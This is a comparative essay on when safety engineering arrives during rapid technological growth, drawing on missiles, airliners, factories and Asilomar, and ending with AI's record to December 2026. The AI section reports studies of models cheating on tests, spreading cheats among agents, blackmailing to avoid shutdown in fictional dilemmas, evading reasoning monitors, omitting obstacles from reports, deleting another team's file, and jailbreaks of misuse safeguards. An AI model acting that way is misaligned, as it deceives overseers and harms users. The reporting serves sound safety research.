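| A technician leaves the switch armed | 0.0020 |
| **The switch fails to block the current (either of these)** | **0.0022** |
| **The motor ignites (both)** | **0.0000033** |

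The exact probability for an OR gate is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is very close to *p* + *q* when both are small. The probability for an AND gate with independent causes is *p* × *q*. The result is about 3.3 ignitions per million missile-years, or one every 300 years in a fleet of 1,000.

The tree also helps engineers choose a repair. Nearly all the risk on the switch side comes from technicians, so a better switch would achieve little. A hatch that won't open while the switch is armed might cut their errors from 0.0020 to 0.0001, which would reduce the risk of ignition by 86%.

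But the low total depends on the two sides being independent. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a flood both shorts the wiring and disables the switch. The risk of ignition is then about 31 times higher, and the fleet can expect an accident every ten years. An analyst who didn't think of floods would underestimate the risk.

Leveson describes an accident that would be even easier to miss. Programmers at an English chemical plant were told to have the computer sound an alarm and leave every control unchanged if anything went wrong. A gearbox ran low on oil just after the computer had added a catalyst and was starting to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a trickle, so the reactor overheated and released its contents. The computer and the reactor's other equipment had all worked as specified, so a fault tree that included only component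 failures would not include this accident. Preventing it required only a change in the order in which the computer opened two valves.

### Whether the method reduced losses

The Air Force Safety Agency reports that serious aircraft accidents fell from more than 10 per 100,000 flying hours in the mid-1950s to fewer than 2 in the late 1980s. The yearly cost of these accidents still rose from about $100 million to nearly $1 billion, roughly doubling after inflation, because each aircraft had become far more expensive. Flying became much safer, but better engines and training could account for a lot of the improvement.

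A comparison of two Navy fighters comes closer to testing the method. The F-4 had no formal system safety programme, while the airframe of the later F-14 did. Up to 1981, the F-4 had 9.52 accidents caused by material failure per 100,000 hours. The F-14's rate was 5.77, or 39% lower, even though new types usually have more accidents in their early years. But the F-14 was also a more modern aircraft from a different company, and the agency accepts that the comparison does not prove that the method works.

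Even with the safety programme, the Navy needed 66 safety changes to the F-14 between 1973 and 1982, at a cost of at least $110 million. Hazard analysis had missed many problems that then had to be found through fly-fix-fly. But the contractor's share of the programme cost only about $5 million over ten years, so saving one aircraft would have paid for it.

Individual cases are more persuasive. A safety engineer studying the PAVE LOW helicopter found that if a radar circuit lost power, the system would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude without warning the pilot. He knew that two other types of aircraft used the same equipment, and the Air Force quickly banned all three from certain low-level missions until it had fixed the fault. Such cases show that the method can catch deadly errors before a crash, but not how many it misses.

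Missiles are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the choice of fuel probably explains most of the difference between the Atlas F and Minuteman records. Four of 71 Atlas F missiles exploded within 18 months, while the Air Force went on to keep about 1,000 Minutemen in silos, and no operational one is known to have exploded there. Minuteman burned solid fuel, so crews did not have to pump dangerous liquids beside it. The Titan II, which still used liquid fuel, had a fatal explosion in Arkansas as late as 1980, after a technician dropped a socket that punctured a tank. Switching to solid fuel removed a hazard by design, as the standard recommends, but the Air Force wanted it largely because the missile could then launch at once, and might have made the switch without any safety programme.

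Overall, the method very likely reduced losses, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Airliners before the jet

Harm from airliners is much better documented, and the propeller era fits poorly with the strong form of the claim. A typical American airliner cruised at about 100 mph in the late 1920s, 180 mph in the late 1930s and 350 mph in the mid-1950s. Meanwhile, passenger deaths on scheduled domestic flights fell from more than 20 per 100 million passenger miles in 1930 to about 3 in 1940 and fewer than 1 in most years of the late 1950s.

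Part of that decline came from longer trips. Most accidents happen near airports, so a longer flight adds miles without adding much danger. But even if the average trip became three times as long, deaths per trip fell by at least 85%, or about 7% a year, while speed more than tripled.

Many changes made aircraft both faster and safer. Metal airframes were stronger as well as sleeker, and pressurised cabins let pilots fly above much of the bad weather. Congress also acted early, passing a law in 1926 that led to federal licences for pilots and aircraft. Airlines supported it because crashes were scaring customers away. Radio beacons and blind-flying instruments followed within a few years.

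### The jet record

Speed jumped again with the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958 and cruised at around 550 mph. Most airliners today cruise at 500 to 570 mph. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but airlines bought only 14. It had one fatal crash in fewer than 100,000 flights, a far higher rate than that of other jets of its time, though one crash is very little evidence.

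Early jets were dangerous. By a widely quoted count, American airlines had about 40 fatal accidents per million jet departures in 1959 and fewer than 2 ten years later. The first number rests on only a few accidents, because so few jets were flying. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) likewise reports dramatic improvement in the first decade. Its worldwide totals and regional rates imply the following averages:

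| Period | Fatal accidents | Departures, millions | Fatal accidents per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2005 | about 550 | about 480 | 1.15 |
| 2006–15 | about 63 | about 234 | 0.27 |
| 2016–25 | 31 | about 285 | 0.11 |

The rate fell most in some of the places where flying was growing fastest. In Asia and the Pacific, the rate was 0.69 in 1996–2005, more than twice the North American rate of 0.30. In 2016–25 it was 0.08, slightly below North America's 0.09.

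Boeing counts three fatal accidents in 33.1 million departures in 2025, or 0.09 per million. In January, an airliner collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people. In October, a cargo plane left the runway in Hong Kong and killed two people in a ground vehicle. In November, another cargo plane lost an engine on takeoff in Louisville, and 14 people died.

Boeing's count omits the year's worst crash, Air India Flight 171, which lost thrust shortly after takeoff in June and killed 260 people. Boeing leaves out accidents whose cause remains undetermined, and so does Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Including the crash raises Boeing's accident rate only to 0.12 but raises the number of deaths from 83 to 343.

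### What made jets safer

Jet engines themselves were an improvement, because they fail much less often than large piston engines. In 1985 American regulators trusted them enough to let some twin-engined airliners fly up to two hours from the nearest airport, which opened new ocean routes. Other changes came one at a time over several decades:

| Change | When it came | What it does |
|---|---|---|
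| Ground-proximity warning | Early 1970s; US requirement from 1975 | Warns pilots that the ground is getting close |
| National incident reporting | 1976 in the US | Collects reports of errors and near misses |
| Crew resource management | 1980s | Trains crews to share information and question the captain |
| Navigation computers and map displays | 1980s | Show pilots where they are |
| Flight envelope protection | 1988 | Stops pilots from stalling or overstressing the aircraft |
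| Terrain warning with a stored map | Late 1990s; on US airliners by 2005 | Warns of high ground ahead |

The first and last devices both warn crews who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. The first measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, so it gave little warning of a steep mountainside. The last compares the aircraft's position with a map, which gives the crew more time to climb.

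One such accident led to both the American warning rule and the national reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early because its crew misunderstood their clearance. It hit a mountain, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss.

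Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and warns others about the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, generally doesn't punish people for unintentional violations they report promptly, unless there was an accident or a crime. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Like doctors' reports of side effects, these reports can't measure how common a problem is. But they let engineers learn from near misses as they would from crashes, which makes fly-fix-fly less dependent on fatal accidents.

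Changes in crew training also followed accidents. In 1978 a United captain circled Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear problem until the aircraft ran out of fuel. His crew had mentioned the fuel but not insisted. Airbus dates the industry's interest in such human errors to the 1970s and says crew resource management became standard in the 1980s.

Airbus gives much of the credit to technology. Aircraft with map displays and terrain warnings had 87% fewer fatal accidents in which crews flew into the ground than the previous generation. The next generation, which added flight envelope protection, had 91% fewer fatal losses of control than the one before it. These figures probably overstate the equipment's effect, because newer aircraft also flew in later decades, with better-trained crews and better air traffic control. Airbus also has an interest in crediting the technology, since its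 own aircraft make 79% of the flights in the newest generation.

The generations of the Boeing 737 are easy to compare because they do much the same job at much the same speed. Boeing reports that the original model of the 1960s had 0.87 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures, the second generation 0.27 and the third 0.08. The rate for the newest, the 737 MAX, is back at 0.27. Its two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Two crashes are too few for a precise rate, and the rate will fall if the MAX keeps flying safely. But the crashes fit Leveson's warning about new technology in an industry that usually learns from old designs.

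### Speed and timing

If capability is measured by speed, nearly the whole jet safety record comes after a plateau, so the strong form of the claim seems to fit it well. The fatal accident rate for North American jets fell from 40 per million departures in 1959 to 0.09 in 2016–25, and it reached the geometric midpoint of 1.9 in about 1969. About half the proportional fall therefore came in the first decade, while airlines were still learning to use a machine that had just made flying much faster.

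After 1969 the North American rate fell by about 6% a year, no faster than deaths per trip fell during the propeller era, when speed was rising steeply. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that safety improvements were delayed until speed leveled off.

Speed is also only one measure of an airliner's capability. The first 707s often had to refuel on the way across the Atlantic, while an Airbus A350 can now fly more than 9,000 miles nonstop. Worldwide jet flights rose from 1.8 million in 1965 to 35.2 million in 2025, according to Airbus.

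The plateau in speed probably helped by keeping designs similar, but the timing of the main safety improvements matches crashes and new electronics much more closely than the start of the plateau in 1958. Missile engineers had no stable design to learn from and could not tolerate crashes, so they developed system safety while range and speed were growing fastest.

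## What made safety work succeed or fail during rapid growth

The table compares the six histories, with airliners and missiles on separate lines.

| Case | Measure of capability | Plateau | First organised safety work | Largest known fall in the harm rate | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steam boilers | Steam pressure | None until long after explosions became rare | 1830, federal boiler research | 1850s on rivers; after 1915 on land (explosion counts only) | Fails | Holds |
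| Cars | Engine power | None lasting | 1940s, crash research | No one period; about 3% a year, 1923–2014 | Fails | Holds |
| Chemical plants | Plant size | Slower growth from about 1973 | About 1963, HAZOP at ICI | Unknown; ICI's own death rate fell 64% in 1968–82 | Undecided | Holds |
| Medicines | New drugs per year | 1950s to 2000s, with a dip after 1962 | 1902 for vaccines, 1938 for other drugs | Unknown | Undecided, but the rules came early | Holds |
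| Software | Size and use of programs | None | 1988, incident response centre | 2019–24, memory flaws in Android (flaws, not harm) | Fails | Holds |
| Airliners | Cruising speed | 1958 | 1926, federal licensing | 1959–69 | Fits the dates | Mostly fails |
| Missiles | Range | None by 1962 | 1960, Air Force safety office | Unknown | Undecided | Holds, with a short delay |

For three of the technologies, whether the strong claim holds depends on how capability is measured. Car design fits the claim if capability means travel speed, which levelled off around 1970, because most of the known safety gains from better vehicles came later. Software fits if capability means clock speed, which stalled in 2004. Airliners fit if it means flight speed, but not if it means range or number of flights, which kept growing. Speeds run into limits such as heat, traffic law and the drag near the speed of sound,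 while people keep finding new uses for the same machine.

Harm on American roads and in airliners was already falling about as fast before growth plateaued, so matching dates in those cases are also weak evidence that safety engineering mostly arrives after a plateau. British boilers before 1870 come closest to supporting that claim.

No case clearly confirms the strong claim, but we lack the harm rates that could refute it for chemical plants, medicines and missiles. The weak claim fits every case except commercial flying. The Wrights worked on controlling their aircraft before powering it, and Congress introduced licences when American airlines had barely started.

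### Which explanations of the delay fit

Learning from accidents best explains when safety work began. The first steamboat Act, the drug law of 1938 and the American chemical engineers' safety centre each followed a disaster by less than a year. Missile engineers and Gee's team at ICI looked for hazards in advance, but explosions and fires had already alarmed people in their industries.

Changes in the law also fit the cases well, because harm fell soon after the Steamboat Act of 1852 and the seat belt laws of the 1980s. The idea that safety needs a settled design fits about half as well. It holds for steamboats and jets, where a fix for one machine also worked on the next, but not for missiles or ICI's new plants. Slow replacement of old equipment explains why safer cars took decades to save most of the lives they could, but not why manufacturers were late to start making them.

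The theory that buyers turn to safety once they have enough performance fits these cases poorly. Ford's customers showed limited interest in safety in 1956. Airlines in 1926 and Microsoft in 2002 did respond to frightened customers, but both wanted to grow further.

The evidence that rising wealth improves safety is mixed. Congress tightened the law on drugs, cars and workplaces between 1962 and 1970, which fits the idea that a richer public demands more safety. But steamboat safety improved most in the 1850s, and airliner safety improved greatly during the Depression. In the short run, prosperity made life more dangerous. DeBlois, in *Has the Industrial Accident Rate Declined Since 1913?*, found that accidental deaths in the United States rose and fell with the business cycle between 1900 and 1924. When orders picked up, firms hired inexperienced workers, brought old machines back into use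 and put off repairs. DeBlois compared the curves by eye and did not calculate a correlation, but Aldrich describes the same pattern in later booms. This is good evidence that rapid growth can harm safety, but it concerns surges in output lasting a few years, whereas the strong claim is about decades of improving technology.

### Factories and the price of an injury

American factories are another useful case because new laws raised the cost of injuries to employers at known dates, while industry was growing quickly. Around 1900, an injured worker had to sue for compensation. The employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had been careless, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had known the risk when taking the job. The economic historian Price Fishback reports that about half the families of workers killed on the job received some payment, averaging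 around a year's income.

Under workers' compensation, employers owe a fixed payment for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault, and in return workers usually give up the right to sue. According to Aldrich, 44 states passed such laws between 1911 and 1921. A federal law of 1908 had already made it easier to sue railways, which raised the cost of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

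The steel figures below come from Chaney and Stoddard's *Statistics of Industrial Accidents in the United States* (1929). The cement, paper and DuPont figures come from Aldrich's book, as cited in The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*. The last two lines come from official series, as given by Aldrich.

| Industry and period | Injuries per million hours, start | End | Fall |
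|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1910–27 | 74.7 | 19.7 | 74% |
| Cement, 1909–39 | 97.0 | 4.3 | 96% |
| DuPont, 1912–37 | 43.2 | 1.9 | 96% |
| Paper, 1920–39 | 46.3 | 15.2 | 67% |
| All manufacturing, 1926–39 | 24.2 | 14.9 | 38% |
| Coal mining, 1931–39 | 89.9 | 69.5 | 23% |

Steel injuries fell by about 7.5% a year while American steel output grew by roughly 70%. The injury rate had fallen to 9.7 by 1939, and half of the decline since 1910 had happened by 1926, before the Depression stopped the industry's growth. For the whole workforce, CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* reports 61 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1913 and 37 in 1933, although the two numbers come from different reporting systems.

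New machinery made the work more dangerous over the same years. Aldrich estimates that between 1869 and 1927 each extra horsepower per worker was associated with an injury rate as much as 3% higher. Safety engineers had to offset this effect before the rate could fall. They put guards on gears and blades, added railings, and fitted locks that kept a machine from starting while its guard was off. Electric motors also helped by replacing the belts and shafts that had carried power across the factory.

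The compensation laws don't explain all of the improvement. The steel rate fell by 31% between 1910 and 1911, but Pennsylvania, the centre of the industry, didn't pass its law until 1915. The drop was also partly temporary, since the rate rose again in 1912. U.S. Steel had already begun its own safety programme, and the US Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* reports that it cut accidents by 43% within a few years. Juries were also becoming more sympathetic to injured workers, so large firms had reason to expect higher costs. The first gains were fairly easy, because the early safety movement was clearing up bad conditions left by years of neglect, as the American Engineering Council's *Safety and Production* says in the late 1920s.

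Comparisons between states are a better test of the laws. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reviews several. James Chelius studied 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that deaths from machinery fell where states adopted compensation. David Buffum reanalysed the same data with more control variables, and in some versions of his analysis the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

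Workers' compensation laws seem to have made coal mining more dangerous. Fishback compared 23 states from 1903 to 1930 and found that compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate. Coal companies paid miners by the ton, so a miner could earn more by loading coal before he propped up the roof. Once he could count on compensation for an injury, he had more reason to take that risk. Miners were also hard to supervise. A mine boss might walk all day to visit 60 men in separate rooms, whereas a factory foreman could watch that many from a catwalk. Paying for accidents was cheaper for the mine owner than hiring enough supervisors to prevent them. Better reporting of deaths could account for part of the increase. *The Impact of Employers' Liability on 19th‐Century U.K. Coalmining Fatalities* (Veljanovski, 2021) found little evidence that the liability reforms of 1880 and 1897 changed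 death rates in British coal mines.

Historians disagree about why the laws worked where they did. The Roots of Progress credits the price they put on injuries. The US Department of Labor thinks this price was too weak an incentive, because a good safety record lowered an employer's insurance premium only slightly. It gives more credit to the insurers' inspectors. Both explanations are probably right, but for different firms. Large companies often insured themselves and paid for each injury directly. Small ones paid much the same premium whatever their record, and Aldrich finds that the laws had little effect on them.

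### Asilomar

In 1973 biologists found a practical way to join DNA from different species and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Although the technique had not yet hurt anyone and there was no industry to regulate, in July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked researchers around the world to hold off on some experiments. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls this reaction "remarkably swift". About seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume.

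Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out what the meeting agreed. Most of the work should go ahead, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. There were four levels:

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
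| Low | No sucking liquids up by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the lab | Copying pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Making a dangerous germ more resistant to antibiotics |

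Researchers were to postpone a few experiments altogether. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying the genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The most inventive idea was to breed bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm even if someone broke the rules. Berg and colleagues expected this to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They also wanted the precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more.

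That is largely what happened. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. The agency began to relax the rules within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, after reassuring tests. In one, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and found that it infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. By 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by altered bacteria.

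Biologists still disagree about whether the pause was worthwhile. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been unjustified. Defenders reply that nobody could have known this in advance and that the delay was short. Officials later relaxed the strict rules, and no known outbreak has come from the experiments they exempted, so the hazard of ordinary recombinant DNA work was probably small. This is much weaker evidence about the experiments that researchers postponed, because officials kept strict rules for dangerous germs and toxins.

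Asilomar is a clear exception to the weak claim, since the organised safety work came before the industry and perhaps before there was any harm to prevent. It provides less support for the idea that such work prevents disasters.

### Which conditions mattered

No condition that might explain success was present every time. The most common pattern is that someone who could change the machine, or how people used it, also had a strong reason to do so. Lawmakers have often overlooked this. Coal owners had to pay for roof falls that only miners could easily prevent, and the steamboat inspectors of 1838 were supposed to judge boilers while living on fees from the boats' owners.

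Making employers pay for accidents worked well in factories, where they controlled the machines, but this kind of liability isn't necessary. The inspectors of 1852 relied on licences and pressure tests, and the 1938 Act required drug companies to submit evidence of safety whether or not an accident would have cost them money.

Within the same factories, the visibility of harm made a large difference to safety work, because anyone could trace a severed hand to a machine but few people traced an illness to a job. Around 1910 the physician Alice Hamilton examined 148 men at one enamel works and found that 92 definitely or probably had lead poisoning. American medical experts then didn't consider industrial disease a serious problem, according to the US Department of Labor. The early compensation laws mostly covered accidents, and Fishback counts only 23 states that covered any occupational disease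 by 1939. Safety work can succeed without visible victims if people search for hazards deliberately, as Gee's team did at ICI and Berg's committee did in biology. Visible harm also isn't enough on its own, since steamboats exploded in public for decades before Congress passed an effective law.

Safety measures spread fastest when they also improved performance. American railway workers used to step between moving wagons to couple them and ride on the roofs to work the brakes. Automatic couplers and air brakes made this unnecessary and also made railways more productive, so companies began installing them after 1888, and Congress required them in 1893. According to Aldrich, coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen fell from 1.73 in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901, and deaths from working the brakes fell from 3.25 to 2.03, while freight traffic roughly doubled. The rate for all other deaths rose from about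 3.5 to 4.5, so the work remained dangerous overall.

By contrast, a boiler's safety valve limited power, so attendants wedged it shut. Seat belts succeeded without making cars work better, but in the United States it took a law to get most drivers to wear them. Studies of successful firms can exaggerate how much safety measures help production. *Safety and Production* found many companies where output rose as accidents fell, but it credited both results to the same good management, so those companies don't show that a guard on a machine raises output.

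Authority to stop work mattered most when a product could reach many people before anyone noticed the harm. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by refusing to approve it. British boiler inspectors could identify a dangerous boiler but not shut it down, and regulators relied on a voluntary agreement to fix the DC-10's cargo door. Cars became steadily safer for decades without anyone halting their sale, so this authority isn't always necessary.

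Knowledge of how failures happen comes closest to being necessary for safety work to succeed. Designers learned from DeHaven's work on falls and crashes how a car should protect its occupants. The engineers of the Therac-25 removed hardware protection because they misunderstood how programs fail. Crude knowledge can be enough, as with the pressure test of 1852, which could expose a weak boiler even if the inspector didn't know why the metal had weakened. Containment can also replace some knowledge, since a sealed laboratory protects people from germs that nobody fully understands. But knowledge doesn't help if it never reaches the people who need it, as happened with the Franklin Institute's boiler report.

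Airlines could learn from crashes because the rest of the fleet could still be fixed after each one. The people of Bhopal had no such chance, because the first large gas release killed thousands. Safety work doesn't require small losses, though, since missile engineers could use hazard analysis instead of learning from accidents. The size of early losses therefore seems to determine which method can work, more than whether any method can.

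### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are far too few to separate the effects of six conditions, especially when several conditions occur together. The cases are also mostly American, and they influenced one another. According to the US Department of Labor, Massachusetts set up a board in 1907 that could write boiler rules without going back to the legislature each time. Wisconsin used the same idea for its factory commission in 1911, and that commission became a model for federal workplace regulation in 1970. Counting boilers and factories as two independent successes would overstate the evidence.

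Industries that survived are easier to study than abandoned ones. Hydrogen passenger airships never became safe enough, and the business ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Leaving out such failures makes safety work look more reliable than it was. It also hides cases where growth plateaued because customers or governments abandoned a technology as too dangerous.

The factory records have the same problem on a smaller scale. The firms with the best figures were often the ones most interested in safety, and *Safety and Production* describes many of the companies it covers as outstanding. DeBlois estimated that 40–60% of industrial deaths and injuries went unreported because no compensation law covered them, and many of these happened in very small workplaces. He also knew of bad records in woodworking and textiles. But Fishback and Kantor note that compensation greatly increased the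 reporting of minor injuries, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

Historians write about boiler explosions, thalidomide and Bhopal because people died. If designers remove a hazard before anyone is hurt, there is no disaster to study and often no record that the danger existed. Early safety work is therefore probably more common than these cases suggest.

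## The record of AI up to December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies first train it on huge amounts of text, then train it further to be useful and aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend. People increasingly use these models as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. If the strong form of the claim holds for AI, most of the improvement in safety is still to come, because capability is growing faster than it did in any of the older cases.

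### Task length and mathematics

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can finish half the time. A task's length is an estimate of how long it would take a skilled person, and most of the tasks are in software. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the length models can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. The doubling time is 196 days if earlier years are included, so growth has sped up. Missile range before 1960 and Intel's clock speeds before 2004 grew far more slowly, though task length is a different kind of quantity.

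METR has few results for the rest of 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in October METR's list gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but had no figures for newer frontier models. METR had said in January that its tests contained few tasks the latest models couldn't do. Reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. That matters when judging a single model, but sevenfold growth is too large for such errors to be hiding a plateau.

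*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

### Why nobody has a harm rate for AI

Researchers can divide road deaths by miles driven, but they can't calculate a comparable rate of harm for AI agents. AI companies publish numbers of users, but there is no public count of the tasks their agents carry out. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. It rates 79% of them as negligible or minor and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and their number would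 rise with use even if agents were becoming safer, just as road deaths rose while driving became safer per mile.

Tests avoid that problem because the tester knows how many times the model ran. Many tests look for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. But testers count cheating in different ways. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The models passed 41.5% of their attempts but only 26.1% without cheating, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of all attempts.

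Explicit instructions not to cheat helped, but not reliably. Kouremetis's measure of cheating, "cheat propensity", fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest warning, but four models cheated more when warned.

Detection is also imperfect. NIST, the US standards institute, describes its counts as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of testing more than 30 systems, later studied cheating by having an AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If monitors improve, measured cheating could rise while actual cheating falls, a problem regulators also have with the side effects of medicines.

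A model's rate of misbehaviour also varies with how people use it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore measure a much lower rate than its customers get when they run hundreds together.

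Even a perfect count of cheating wouldn't measure how much damage each case does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage. Chemical firms had the same problem when they replaced several small plants with one large one, where a single accident could do more damage.

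So misbehaviour per attempt has fallen on some tests, but whether harm per use is falling is unknown.

### Safeguards against misuse

The largest measured gain is in protection against people who want a model's help to do harm. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and run separate programs to detect them. A jailbreak gets past these protections, and a universal jailbreak does so for a wide range of forbidden requests.

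The UK AI Security Institute asked its experts to find universal jailbreaks for requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. This took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Over the same period, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could do was doubling about every eight months. The protections therefore became much stronger while capability was growing fast, which would be uncommon if the strong form of the claim were true.

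This comparison covers only two systems, though, and the institute's experts got past the protections of every system they tested. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended areas, and the protections against other kinds of request were often much easier to get past. Protections on open-weight models have improved less because anyone can download these models and easily remove the protections. The institute measured how much effort experts needed, not how much harm people attempted or caused.

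Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of tests, has newer results. Attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded on 2.9% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 24 attempts on the first and 11 on the second. The number of attempts needed could be much higher, because attempts that use the same trick probably succeed or fail together, and a company may ban someone who keeps trying. Still, a patient attacker has a better chance of success than the rate for a single attempt suggests.

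### Alignment training that carried over

Anthropic found in 2025 that its models and those of other companies would sometimes do serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and also that he is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it chose the harmful option in three such dilemmas:

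| Additional training | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do harm in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last row matters most. The advice examples differed from the test because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They also contained one twenty-eighth as much text as the examples in the row above. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of tests than the models trained on close copies of the test dilemmas.

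Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. In another experiment, these documents and stories about well-behaved AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

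Kutasov and colleagues also describe how safety scores can mislead. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. BP was similarly misled before the Texas City explosion, when it treated its injury rate as a measure of process safety.

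Anthropic applied the better methods to every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 on, and Opus 4.5 never chose the harmful option in the fictional dilemmas. But Anthropic's auditing could not rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action, and most of the experiments used smaller models.

Seven months later, Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less positive. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over from advice to a particular family of dilemmas, while Lindsey was describing alignment training in general. He was also writing after a summer in which newer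 models had misbehaved in ways the dilemmas did not cover. His judgement is probably the better guide to how a new model will behave in a new situation, although he does not give a rate.

Lindsey also describes how growth is making safety work harder. Developers can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is therefore working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

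OpenAI's newest model also has mixed results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had stopped it from doing the work. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool greatly reduced these omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as saying that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The signs that it knew it was in a test make the good results harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than at work.

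### Models of the same age with very different records

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

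| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
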